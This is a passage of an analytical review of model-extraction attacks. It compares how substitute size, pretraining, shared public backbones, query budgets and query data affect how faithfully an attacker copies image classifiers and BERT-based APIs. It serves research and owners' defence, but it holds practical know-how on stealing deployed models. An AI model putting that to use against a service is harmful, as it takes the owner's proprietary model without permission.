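The claim that harder data needs a larger network has weaker support. If it were true, ResNet-34 should gain most on CINIC-10, the hardest data, and least on the generated pictures, the easiest. At 45,000 queries, its average gain was instead largest on the generated pictures, at 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 on CINIC-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 and the generated pictures do follow the expected order at the two smallest budgets, where ResNet-34 was on average level or slightly ahead with CINIC-10, and 1.0 and 2.3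 points behind with the generated pictures.

The number of wins also varies as much by target as by dataset. The ResNet-34 substitute wins 7 of 15 comparisons when the target is SimpleNet, 7 of 15 when it is the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and 11 of 15 when it is the pretrained ResNet-34. This doesn't support the older rule, since the two ResNet-34 targets are the same size. But something about the pretrained target favoured the larger copy, perhaps its more accurate labels or the pretraining it shares with the substitutes. The evidence that the data determine which copy wins is therefore no stronger than the evidence that the target does.

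The experiment also didn't vary the target's task. Oliynyk and colleagues propose looking at that task's complexity, but all their targets learned CIFAR-10, and only the attacker's images changed. CIFAR-10 is the usual choice in this field, appearing in 38 of the 47 attack papers in the later review. CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, appears in eight. The larger ResNet might pull ahead earlier or later on a task with 100 or 1,000 classes.

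### How much of the difference is noise

Most of the gaps in the table are small. The median is 1.3 points, and 19 of the 45 are under one point. Each test uses 10,000 images, so a fidelity p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / 10,000)

which is 0.3 points when p is 90%. That covers only the choice of test images. The choice of training images and the randomness of training add more, and the tables in *Attackers Can Do Better* give a single score for each combination, with no sign of repeated runs. Juuti and colleagues, by comparison, ran each of their pairings ten times.

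Some of the scores suggest that the extra noise is considerable. When ResNet-18 copied the pretrained target from generated pictures, its fidelity fell from 72.14% with 5,000 queries to 70.63% with 10,000 and 69.16% with 20,000, then rose to 74.00% with 45,000. More labels should not normally make a copy worse. The additional generated pictures may have harmed this copy, but the ResNet-34 copy improved at every step with the same kind of data. The largest gap in the table, 5.05 points in favour of ResNet-18, comes from its unexpectedly high score at 5,000 queries.

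The results on original data allow a rough estimate of the noise. Of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10,000 are used to test every model and the attacker has the other 50,000, so the attacker's pool must include every image the targets were trained on. Networks usually label their own training images almost perfectly, so the three targets should return nearly identical labels, and the three attacks at each budget are nearly repeats of one another. Here are the copies' accuracies, in percent, in the order SimpleNet target, ResNet-34 from scratch and ResNet-34 pretrained.

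| Queries | ResNet-18 copies | ResNet-34 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.20, 82.31, 82.56 | 81.70, 79.35, 81.61 |
| 5,000 | 89.33, 89.11, 88.73 | 88.37, 88.54, 90.29 |
| 10,000 | 92.05, 92.01, 92.07 | 92.60, 91.91, 92.26 |
| 20,000 | 93.46, 93.35, 93.87 | 94.64, 94.73, 94.79 |
| 45,000 | 95.28, 95.29, 95.39 | 96.29, 96.67, 96.49 |

At 20,000 and 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 copies lead by about 1.2 points on average. This advantage is probably real, because scores for the same architecture differ by no more than about half a point. At 5,000 queries the averages are equal. At 1,000 queries the ResNet-34 copies trail by 1.5 points on average, but their own scores span 2.35 points. The lowest of the three, 79.35%, is from the copy that also trailed by 3.76 points in fidelity, the largest deficit on original data. The evidence that a larger network helps when data are plentiful is therefore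 stronger than the evidence that it hurts when data are scarce.

This table measures accuracy, and a larger copy helps less if the attacker wants fidelity. With 45,000 queries to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the larger copy was 1.38 points more accurate but agreed with the target only 0.10 points more often, because much of its extra accuracy came from images that the target got wrong.

When two copies differ by two or three points of fidelity at the same number of queries, the better one can need only half as many queries to match the other. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends comparing how many queries two attacks need to reach the same fidelity. On CINIC-10, against the pretrained target, the ResNet-34 copy reached 89.29% with 10,000 queries and the ResNet-18 copy reached 89.12% with 20,000.

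Two copies with equal scores may also not be interchangeable, because they can disagree with the target on different images. A fidelity of 93.40% on 10,000 images leaves 660 disagreements, and 93.50% leaves 650, but these need not be the same images. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that attacks with similar overall scores may produce copies that disagree on different examples. It compares attack methods, with the architecture fixed for each kind of data, so how far this applies to two ResNets is unknown.

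The query budget and the data both mattered much more than the choice of ResNet. With a target trained from scratch, going from 1,000 to 45,000 queries raised ResNet-18's fidelity by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 points on CINIC-10. For an attacker choosing between two pretrained ResNets, Zhao and colleagues overstate the importance of architecture when they write in their August 2025 survey that the choice of architecture fundamentally determines the potential for success. These results support prioritizing data over model size more strongly than they support matching the size to the data.

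### Large networks and small datasets

Research on ordinary training also gives reason to doubt that an attacker with few queries needs a smaller network. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained many architectures on subsets of standard image collections, from a few examples per class up to the full set, and repeated some comparisons with 30 random starts. With only about 2.3 ImageNet pictures per class, a ResNet-101 with four times the usual channels, and so 16 times the parameters, did no worse than the standard version. Near-best performance required about the same width with 10,000 images as with 1.2 million.

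They also compared different architectures and found no pair whose ranking clearly reversed as the dataset grew, provided both networks were large enough and well tuned. They conjecture that if one such architecture is better than another at one dataset size, it will be better at every size. If that holds for extraction, ResNet-34 should match or beat ResNet-18 at 1,000 queries too, and the reversals seen with few queries should shrink or disappear with repeated runs.

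The two sets of experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Bornschein and colleagues used true labels and made networks larger by widening them, whereas ResNet-34 is deeper than ResNet-18. The WideResNet results in the previous section also showed no penalty for width. A deeper network may be harder to train on few images even when a wider one is not. The training procedure could also matter. Bornschein and colleagues trained for as many steps on small datasets as on large ones and chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and dataset size. A ResNet-34 with 1,000 labelled images might also need as many steps as it would with more images, and a learning rate chosen for that dataset size.

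Oliynyk and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues among the studies in which more complex substitutes did worse, but the figures in that study mostly show the opposite. Liu and colleagues used 20 million generated queries to attack a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and could see the target's probabilities. In all three attacks that used a trained image generator, a ResNet-34 copy agreed with the target slightly more often than a ResNet-18 copy, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. They conclude that copies generally improve with more parameters, with two exceptions that they attribute to the networks' designs. DenseNet-121 did well with only 7 million parameters, and VGG-16 did badly with 134 million (77.2% agreement in their own attack, against 92.2% for ResNet-34). These exceptions are a reason to consider the type of architecture, but they are poor evidence that a larger network of the same type makes a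 worse copy.

### Why SimpleNet came last

SimpleNet made the worst copy in all 45 combinations of target, data and budget. It was also the least accurate target. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that its capacity is probably too limited to learn CIFAR-10 any better, but there are several reasons to doubt this explanation.

*Lets keep it simple* reports 95.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a SimpleNet with 5.48 million parameters, well above the 91.76% of the SimpleNet target. Even the versions with under half a million parameters are slightly more accurate than that target. The target's lower accuracy therefore seems to result from how it was trained. The paper also advises trying other training settings before changing an architecture, because the architecture is usually not the cause of poor results.

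A SimpleNet also has enough capacity to copy a SimpleNet target perfectly, since the target is itself a SimpleNet. Yet with 1,000 original images, the SimpleNet copy had a fidelity of 50.39%, while the ResNet-18 copy reached 81.31%. With 45,000 images, the scores were 90.61% and 91.71%. The gap shrank from 31 points to one as the labelled set grew, whereas a shortage of capacity should have widened it. A network that starts from random parameters and has to learn everything from the attacker's images would show this pattern.

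SimpleNet fell furthest behind on the generated pictures, even though they were the easiest data and, under a rule that fits the network to the data, a small network should do best on them. At 45,000 queries against the pretrained target, its fidelity was 51.01%, compared with 74.00% for ResNet-18. With original data the gap was about five points. SimpleNet's lack of pretraining is a more plausible explanation than its size, since the ResNets had already learned from real photographs before the attack. The experiment did not include a SimpleNet pretrained on ImageNet or a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, either of which would have separated the two causes.

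### Testing whether an architecture suits the task

Oliynyk and colleagues suggest a way to choose the substitute without knowing the target's architecture, which is to train a candidate network on the original data with the true labels. If the network learns the original task well, it is complex enough.

Most real attackers could not run this test, because they lack the original images and their true labels. An attacker who had both could train a classifier directly and would have little need to steal one, except to reproduce the target's mistakes.

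An attacker can use labelled data from the same problem domain as a partial stand-in for the target's own data when comparing designs. On CINIC-10, Darlow and colleagues reported error rates of 8.74% for DenseNet-121 (7.0 million parameters), 9.73% for ResNet-18 (11.2 million) and 12.23% for VGG-16 (14.7 million). An attacker can learn from such a test which design suits a kind of picture, and size alone would have been a bad guide here. It is an open question whether the same order would hold when the networks learn from a target's labels and are tested on the target's own test images.

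The test also depends on how the candidate is trained. The accuracies of the three targets serve as a partial trial of the test. ResNet-34 beat SimpleNet by 1.85 points when both were trained from scratch, but pretraining raised ResNet-34's score by 3.53 points. An attacker could therefore reject an architecture because of the candidate's starting parameters. The paper does not report ResNet-18's accuracy on the full dataset, so readers cannot tell whether the test would have picked the better of the two ResNets. A test on the full dataset would also give the same answer to an attacker with 1,000 queries as to one with 45,000, although their choices should differ under the proposed rule.

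Zhang and colleagues recommend searching for the architecture during the attack, using the query results. The attacker does not need the original data for this, because they can train several candidates on the same labels and compare them on labelled images held back from training. Trying another architecture then takes more computing time but no further queries. But the held-back images resemble the attacker's data and may not resemble the target's. With generated images, the ResNet-18 copies agreed with their targets on at least 88% of the held-back images but on only 66% to 79% of the real test images.

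The owner, by contrast, has everything needed to run the original test. If a small public network trained on the true labels does the task almost as well as the deployed one, the owner should not count on the deployed network's size to make it hard to copy.

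## The case for a strong pretrained model

If SimpleNet came last because it started from random parameters, a substitute's size matters less than what it has learned before the attacker's first query. Raj and Varma's recommendation follows from this. A few thousand labels are too few to teach a network what fur, wheels or window frames look like. A pretrained network has already learned that, so it can use the labels to learn where the target separates one class from another. On this view, large substitutes do well mainly because the best pretrained networks tend to be large.

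### The same network with and without pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by keeping the substitute's design fixed and changing only its starting parameters. Their target was a ResNet-34 with 78.4% accuracy on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object. The attacker sent it 10,000 Caltech-256 pictures and got probabilities back. A ResNet-34 substitute starting from ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, while one starting from random parameters reached 20.1%. Without pretraining, size made almost no difference, as a ResNet-18 reached 21.8% and a ResNet-50 reached 21.1%.

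Pretraining therefore raised the score by 58 points, while doubling the number of parameters didn't raise it at all. The comparison isn't quite a fair test of size, however. The attacker had about 39 pictures per class, too few for any of these networks to learn the task from scratch, and extra capacity can't help a network that has barely learned anything. Adding queries helped much less than pretraining. Against a more accurate ResNet-50 target, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch scored 22.4% with 10,000 Caltech-256 pictures and 29.7% with 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

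Oliynyk and colleagues object that the pretraining data in this experiment overlapped with the target's training data, which gave the attacker an advantage. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found that 42% of Caltech-256's labels also appear in ImageNet, so the pretrained substitute had already seen many of the classes. But a good copy doesn't require such overlap. German traffic signs share no labels with ImageNet, yet Atli and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-34 recovered 97% of the accuracy of a traffic-sign target that was itself pretrained. However, they used 100,000 queries and didn't compare the result with a copy that had no pretraining.

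Pretraining also helps with text. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied classifiers built on BERT, a public language model from Google, and also built their substitutes on BERT. One target classified sentences as positive or negative. The attacker sent it 67,349 strings of randomly chosen words, and the copy agreed with the target on 92.8% of real sentences. Using real text from Wikipedia instead raised agreement only to 94.9%. The random strings contained almost no usable English, so the substitute must have learned English mostly from its pretraining. Krishna and colleagues also found that copying is easier when the attacker starts from a pretrained model.

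### Four substitutes against seven targets

The main evidence on images comes from Raj and Varma. They built targets from seven pretrained networks (four ResNets and three vision transformers) for each of three tasks, CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 and Indoor-67 (indoor scenes). The four substitutes were a ResNet-34, a ViT-B/16, a ViT-L/16 and a second ViT-B/16 from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Each attack used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and hard labels.

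The table shows the percent agreement between a ViT-L/16 substitute and each target. "Last" means the owner trained only the target's last layer, and "all" means the owner fine-tuned every layer.

| Target | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-10, all | Indoor-67, last | Indoor-67, all | Caltech-256, last | Caltech-256, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.20 | 90.89 | 40.22 | 41.27 | 46.23 | 44.58 |
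| ResNet-34 | 77.85 | 93.96 | 39.63 | 41.42 | 52.39 | 52.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.56 | 93.80 | 44.70 | 48.28 | 44.80 | 60.23 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.39 | 93.10 | 36.72 | 49.48 | 56.75 | 61.67 |
| ViT-S/16 | 82.31 | 94.01 | 49.70 | 55.97 | 54.22 | 62.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.10 | 91.06 | 46.79 | 53.96 | 54.72 | 56.98 |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.28 | – | 60.52 | – | 62.94 | – |

Raj and Varma conclude that targets built on foundation models (their term for large, broadly pretrained networks such as the ViTs) are easier to steal, and that owners must choose between accuracy and privacy. The figures mostly support these conclusions when the owner trained only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 73.20% for the ResNet-18 target and 94.28% for the ViT-L/16 target. But when the owner fine-tuned every layer, agreement on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same for both targets tested, at 90.89% for ResNet-18 and 91.06% for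 ViT-B/16.

The ResNet targets seemed safer in large part because they were worse classifiers. With only its last layer trained, the ResNet-18 target was 80.74% accurate on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning every layer raised its accuracy to 96.54%, and it became easy to copy. ResNets that were as accurate as ViTs were about as easy to copy. On CIFAR-10, a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a ViT-L/16 with only its last layer trained were both 97.6% accurate, and the substitute agreed with the ResNet 93.80% of the time and with the ViT 94.28% of the time. On Indoor-67, a fully fine-tuned ResNet-101 had 82.61% accuracy and 49.48% agreement, while a ViT-B/16 with only its last layer trained had 82.76% accuracy and 46.79% agreement.

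Accuracy doesn't fully explain agreement, because fine-tuning every layer of the Indoor-67 ResNet-18 raised its accuracy by 21 points but the copy's agreement by only one point. Still, an owner who replaces a ViT with an equally accurate ResNet shouldn't expect much protection from the change.

For a fixed target, agreement varies with the attacker's choice of substitute model. Against a ViT-B/16 trained on Indoor-67, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 25.44% agreement and a ViT-L/16 reached 46.79%. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-34 reached 64.53%, the ViT-L/16 73.20%, and the CLIP version of ViT-B/16 77.12%. The CLIP network has less than a third of ViT-L/16's parameters, so size is unlikely to explain its lead.

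On Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, the ResNet-34 substitute matched or beat the ViTs against the smaller targets and fell behind only as the targets became larger. This counts against the advice to use the strongest public model whatever the target is.

Raj and Varma also varied the number of queries from 2,000 to 20,000 and tried two more selective ways of choosing the images. ViT targets remained easier to copy than ResNet targets in all these checks. They used only one substitute, a ViT-B/16, so it is unknown whether the ranking of substitutes would change with the number of queries.

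### When only the last layer is left to copy

Raj and Varma explain their results by the parts that the two networks share. A classifier of this kind has a backbone φ, which turns a picture x into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer that scores each class c:

f(x) = the class c with the highest value of w_c · φ(x) + b_c

An owner who trains only the last layer leaves φ identical to the public download. An attacker with the same download already has φ and needs only the weights w_c and b_c. For a ViT-L/16 with 1,024 features and ten classes, that is 10 × (1,024 + 1) = 10,250 parameters out of 303 million.

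A strong pretrained model may help the attacker even if the target uses a different backbone. If the model's features already put cats in one cluster and trucks in another, many slightly different boundaries between the clusters give the same labels, so the copy doesn't have to find the target's exact one. Raj and Varma drew two-dimensional maps of the features and found that, before any training on CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 separated its classes well, while the ResNets separated them less cleanly.

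The maps illustrate the idea but don't test it. The supplementary results include a better test, in which the target and substitute start from the same public network and only the last layer of each is trained. The table compares these matched copies with the ViT-L/16 copies of the same targets.

| Target | Task | Matched copy | ViT-L/16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Indoor-67 | 58.73 | 49.70 |
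| ViT-S/16 | Caltech-256 | 61.23 | 54.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | Indoor-67 | 51.49 | 46.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | Caltech-256 | 61.14 | 54.72 |

All three ViTs learned from the same images, so pretraining data can't explain the differences. The smaller copy won every time, by 4.7 to 9.0 points, although ViT-L/16 has 14 times as many parameters as ViT-S/16. Noise is an unlikely explanation too. Raj and Varma report the attack on ViT-L/16 by ViT-L/16 twice, and the two scores differ by at most two points on any task. (The table omits CIFAR-10 because the two sets of results give different accuracies for the ViT-B/16 target, 94.12% and 86.93%.)

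These results support the old advice to match the target, but by using the same public backbone rather than a model of the same size. An owner who announces which public model a service uses may therefore be making the service easier to copy.

A shared backbone isn't enough if its features are poor. A ResNet-18 copy of the Caltech-256 ResNet-18 target had exactly the target's features but agreed with it only 25.27% of the time, while the ViT-L/16 copy agreed 46.23% of the time. The quality of the pretraining also matters. Raj and Varma tested three versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in pretraining: the usual method, DINO (which trains without labels) and CLIP. On Indoor-67, the copy agreed with the target 51.49% of the time with the usual pretraining, 57.91% with DINO and 69.70% with CLIP. On Caltech-256, the figures were 61.14%, 62.19% and 71.39%, in the same order.

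Model size had much less effect. The ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 pairs with the usual pretraining agreed on 61.23%, 61.14% and 60.95% of Caltech-256 images. On Indoor-67, the smallest and largest pairs agreed about equally often, at 58.73% and 58.51%, and the middle pair agreed less often. I know of no stronger evidence in this literature that parameter count is incidental, but the target changes along with the substitute in each pair.

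*Gecko* (2026) tests the shared-backbone explanation more directly. It describes a service in which the customer's device runs a public pretrained backbone and the company's private last layer works on the encrypted features. As a control, the researchers copied an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 with 94.54% accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of 101 kinds of object. A pretrained ResNet-50 trained on the probabilities returned for 6,400 ImageNet queries reached 93.11% accuracy.

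The new service, at 95.48% accuracy, was harder to copy. A substitute with every layer fine-tuned reached 85.71%, and one with the service's backbone kept frozen reached 83.38%. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, using the service's backbone instead of a different one did not consistently help.

This seems to contradict Raj and Varma, but the last layer in *Gecko* is unusual. It receives 104,000 features drawn from many depths of the backbone, so with 101 classes it has about 10.5 million weights. The last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, so it would have about 207,000 weights. The kind of feature also matters, since copies became 19 to 27 points more accurate when the researchers used only the backbone's final features, expanded to about the same total. Final features contain little that doesn't help tell objects apart, so this result fits the idea that well-sorted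 features make the last layer easy to copy.

The evidence is mixed on whether pretraining helps attackers make adversarial examples. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that examples made from the public backbone alone worked better than a strong query-based attack against models fine-tuned from that backbone. But in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested commercial vision services, pretrained substitutes for object classification were worse at untargeted attacks, which aim for any mistake, and better at targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one.

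### What changed along with size

The 21-point gap between ResNet-34 and ViT-L/16 on Indoor-67 has at least four possible causes. ViT-L/16 has 14 times as many parameters, learned from about 12 times as many images, and is a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Raj and Varma also fine-tuned every layer of the ResNet-34 substitute but only the last layer of the ViTs.

The difference in training could have favoured either the ResNet or the ViT. Adjusting 21 million parameters with 4,500 labelled images could have hurt the ResNet by spoiling good features. But in *Gecko*, fine-tuning every layer beat freezing the backbone at every budget from 200 queries upward. If the same holds for ViTs and hard labels, Raj and Varma understated how good the ViT copies could be.

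Other comparisons help separate size from pretraining. Atli and colleagues attacked pretrained ResNet-34 targets with a pretrained VGG-16, which has about six times as many parameters. The VGG-16 reached 90.1% accuracy on traffic signs and 82.9% on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-34 substitute reached 94.8% and 88.2%. The larger network was about five points less accurate on both tasks, although the ResNet-34 had the advantage of matching the target's architecture. Within the same family, the gain from using a pretrained ResNet-34 instead of a pretrained ResNet-18 was usually a point or two, even with plenty of queries.

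None of these experiments compares a large, weakly pretrained network with a small, strongly pretrained one on the same target. Comparing a randomly initialized ViT-L/16 with a small CLIP model, both trained on the same labels, would answer the question more directly than any result so far.

### Whether the training history has to match

In 2019, Atli and colleagues found that copying worked well when both the target and the copy started from pretrained networks. They copied five ResNet-34 targets, all fine-tuned from public weights, by training a pretrained ResNet-34 on 100,000 ImageNet photographs labelled with the target's full probabilities. The copies recovered 97% of the target's accuracy on Caltech-256 and traffic signs, 93% on CIFAR-10, 91% on bird species and 75% on retina scans.

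Recovery fell for two small targets trained from scratch, to 59% for a five-layer traffic-sign network and 73% for a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network. A VGG-16 substitute did little better, at 61% and 76%.

The targets' architecture and training method also changed, so the drop in the copies' accuracy doesn't by itself show that training from scratch protects a target. Input resolution probably changed too. Atli and colleagues list two image sizes for these datasets, 32 and 224 pixels a side, and enlarged the images for the pretrained classifiers, so the small targets probably took 32-pixel images. A mismatch in resolution considerably lowered copies' accuracy in the experiments by Lee and colleagues and could explain much of the drop here.

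Small targets don't seem inherently hard to copy either, since Pal and colleagues' matched copies agreed with small convolutional targets on about 85% of traffic signs or more. In Atli and colleagues' experiment, the traffic-sign copy was right on 54.5% of test images and the target was wrong on 8.5%, so the two could have agreed on at most 63%. The papers used different targets, but a mismatch in resolution, architecture or pretraining is more likely to have caused the low score than any protection from training from scratch.

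Oliynyk and colleagues tested SimpleNet, a substitute without pretraining. With 45,000 generated pictures, its fidelity was 68.34% to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 51.01% to the pretrained ResNet-34. Both targets have the same architecture, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one from 2019. The gap grew steadily from one percentage point at 1,000 queries to 17 at 45,000, so a single unlucky run can't explain it.

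They advise attackers to follow the target's training strategy. If that is right, pretrained substitutes should do better against the pretrained target. The table gives each substitute's fidelity to the pretrained ResNet-34 minus its fidelity to the one trained from scratch, in percentage points, at 45,000 queries.

| Attacker's data | SimpleNet, from scratch | ResNet-18, pretrained | ResNet-34, pretrained |
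|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.08 | +2.04 | +3.34 |
| CINIC-10 | −4.25 | +2.12 | +2.99 |
| Generated | −17.33 | −3.28 | −1.06 |

On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, the results match what the advice implies. On generated pictures, the pretrained copies also did worse against the pretrained target, so the pictures must have been part of the problem. The pretrained target's labels may have contained too little information about how it classifies real photographs. It gave 96.78% of the generated validation pictures their intended label, compared with 91.40% for the target trained from scratch. A substitute trained on labels that nearly repeat the prompts may learn to recognise generated cats without learning much about how the target treats real ones. This would affect SimpleNet most, because it had not been trained on any real photographs.

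Training history does seem to matter, but the results support only half of the advice. SimpleNet was trained from scratch, like one of the targets, yet it copied that target less well than either pretrained ResNet did, with every kind of data and at every budget. The substitutes also differ in architecture, but these results don't justify giving up pretraining to match a target that lacks it.

These results also give an owner little reason to train the target from scratch. Doing so lowered the ResNet-34 target's accuracy by about 3.5 points, and the fidelity of the best copy, made with 45,000 original images, fell by about the same amount.

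## Whether harder data makes a better copy

Oliynyk and colleagues found that the attacker's pictures mattered more than the choice between two pretrained networks. When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a ResNet-18 copy reached 93.40% fidelity with 45,000 original images and 77.28% with 45,000 generated ones. They conclude that an attacker should look for harder data to send to the target. A harder target task, however, generally works against the attacker.

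### How to tell hard data from easy data

Researchers usually measure a dataset's difficulty by training a standard network on one part of it and measuring the error rate on another. Darlow and colleagues ran six networks on CINIC-10 and got error rates from 8.55% to 18.00%, so a comparison between datasets means little unless it uses the same network. The error rate also depends on the number and size of the pictures, not only on what they show. Darlow and colleagues consider CIFAR-100 arguably harder than ImageNet because it has only 600 pictures per class, and ImageNet harder once its pictures are shrunk to 32 pixels a side.

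Another measure scores individual pictures. Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves*, show a picture to five different networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of difficulty. If p_c is the share of networks that choose class c, the score is the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 2.32 when each gives a different answer.

As a third measure, Oliynyk and colleagues score the copy on images held back from the attacker's set and on the target's test images. If the copy does worse on the held-back images, they count the attacker's data as harder than the target's. The table gives the fidelity, in percent, of ResNet-18 copies of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

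| Attacker's data | Queries | Held-back pictures | Target's test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 67.70 | 71.49 | −3.79 |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 77.88 | 89.64 | −11.76 |
| Generated | 1,000 | 91.22 | 66.32 | +24.90 |
| Generated | 45,000 | 92.94 | 77.28 | +15.66 |

The two scores are very similar with original data. CINIC-10 is the hardest of the three sets by this measure, and the generated pictures are the easiest.

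However, the gap depends on more than difficulty. It changes by 8 or 9 points between the smallest and largest budgets, although the pictures are equally hard at both. It also reflects how unfamiliar the pictures are to the target. With 45,000 CINIC-10 queries, the copy gave the true label for only 71.02% of the held-back pictures. In Darlow and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained on CINIC-10's true labels was right about 90% of the time. The training sets differed in size, but the copy more likely scored lower because the target, which was trained only on CIFAR-10, mislabelled many of the unfamiliar pictures. The copy and the target gave the same wrong label on at least 7% of the held-back pictures.

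The generated pictures were easy only for networks trained on them. The target, which was trained on real photographs, labelled them almost as accurately as it labelled real test images. But networks trained on the generated pictures do much worse on real photographs, which suggests that the generated set is narrow rather than easy.

### Why easy data makes an attacker overconfident

A real attacker sees only the score on held-back pictures. With 45,000 generated pictures, the attacker would expect about 93% fidelity and get 77%. The held-back pictures come from the same generator as the training pictures, so they also show clear, whole animals and vehicles. A copy can match the target on nearly all of them without learning how the target labels a blurred or half-hidden cat. With CINIC-10, the held-back score underestimates fidelity, because the held-back pictures include many odd cases that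 are rare in the target's test set.

Overconfidence can also lead the attacker to choose the wrong copy. When ResNet-18 copied the pretrained target from generated pictures, its held-back fidelity rose from 96.46% at 5,000 queries to 97.10% at 20,000, while its true fidelity fell by three points. At 45,000 queries, this copy had higher held-back fidelity than the copy of SimpleNet (97.50% against 90.80%) but lower true fidelity (74.00% against 78.78%). With CINIC-10, the held-back scores were too low, but they put the three targets in the right order at every budget and rose whenever the true scores rose. Harder data therefore helped the attacker judge progress more reliably, whether or not it improved the copy.

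For the same reason, an owner who runs a trial attack should score the copy on the inputs customers really send.

### Original, problem-domain and generated pictures

If harder data made better copies, CINIC-10 should produce the best ones. The table shows the fidelity, in percent, of ResNet-18 copies of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

| Attacker's data | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
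|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (original) | 82.50 | 88.54 | 91.01 | 92.40 | 93.40 |
| CINIC-10 | 71.49 | 82.24 | 84.69 | 87.52 | 89.64 |
| Generated | 66.32 | 69.52 | 73.40 | 76.19 | 77.28 |

The original images make the best copy at every budget, although they are easier than CINIC-10. A thousand of them make a better copy than 45,000 generated images, and 10,000 make a better copy than 45,000 images from CINIC-10. Both results also hold for the other two targets.

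*Attackers Can Do Better* states in its introduction that attacks work better when the attacker's data are harder than the original data. Its conclusion is narrower and fits the results better: among data from the same problem domain, the harder set beat the easier one. But that conclusion is based on only two sets, CINIC-10 and the generated pictures, which differ in much more than difficulty.

One difference is the overlap described earlier. About two in nine CINIC-10 pictures come from CIFAR-10, and Oliynyk and colleagues do not mention removing them, though they could easily have identified them from the file names. If they kept these pictures and sampled CINIC-10 at random, each CINIC-10 copy learned from about the number of CIFAR-10 pictures shown in the table. The last column gives the fidelity of copies trained on roughly that many CIFAR-10 pictures alone.

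| CINIC-10 queries | Expected originals among them | Fidelity | Fidelity with originals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 1,100 | 82.24 | 82.50 (1,000 images) |
| 20,000 | about 4,400 | 87.52 | 88.54 (5,000 images) |
| 45,000 | about 10,000 | 89.64 | 91.01 (10,000 images) |

If Oliynyk and colleagues left the originals in, the tens of thousands of harder ImageNet pictures added nothing to what the originals could have done alone. If they removed the originals, the same scores would show that other photographs of the same objects make good queries, each about a fifth as useful as an original. The case for harder data depends heavily on which they did.

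The part of CINIC-10 they used also matters, because its test set contains all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker who drew from that set would train the copy on some of the images later used to evaluate it. The training and validation sets contain no CIFAR-10 test images.

The two sets also differ in realism and variety. Oliynyk and colleagues used 32 descriptions to generate birds but only one each for airplanes, cats, deer, dogs and trucks, and they report that the generator sometimes produced very similar pictures from the same description. They also instructed it to avoid cropped views and blurry backgrounds, which real photographs often have. These choices made the pictures easier, less varied and less like the target's images, and any of these differences could explain the low scores.

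Not every hard picture is informative. Darlow and colleagues note that the "deer" in CINIC-10 include some cows and goats. The target has no class for goats, so it has to give a goat one of its ten labels. That makes the picture hard, but a copy can learn little from the label about how the target separates deer from horses.

### What unrelated pictures reveal

Closeness to the original data seems to matter more than difficulty, and a stricter test of this is to use queries unrelated to the target's task. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 95.54% accuracy and returned probabilities. With 5,000 original images and no other queries, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy. They then gave the attacker only 500 originals and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with other images. The copy reached 75.33% when these were photographs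 of house numbers and 47.24% when they were random noise. About 49,500 pictures of house numbers thus improved the copy nearly as much as another 4,500 originals.

Shafran and colleagues use a simple example to explain how a picture of a house number can help to copy a classifier of animals and vehicles. Suppose the target separates two classes with the line y = αx, and real inputs have x between 20 and 80. If the line continues unchanged outside that range, queries from there reveal α just as well as real inputs do, but if the boundary bends at 20 and 80, they reveal only the bends. Unrelated queries therefore help only as far as the target classifies them by the same rules as its ordinary inputs.

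To test this, they built a version of the target that gave false but consistent answers whenever its confidence was low. The benefit of unrelated queries then shrank or vanished, and some copies ended up worse than those made from originals alone. They present this as an experiment, not a defence, and using it would make the target less accurate. Even at the mildest setting, the target's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4%, because the rule also caught some genuine inputs. The false answers reduced the benefit less when the queries were made of real words, since these queries share many words with genuine inputs. That may be why random strings of words worked so well in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues.

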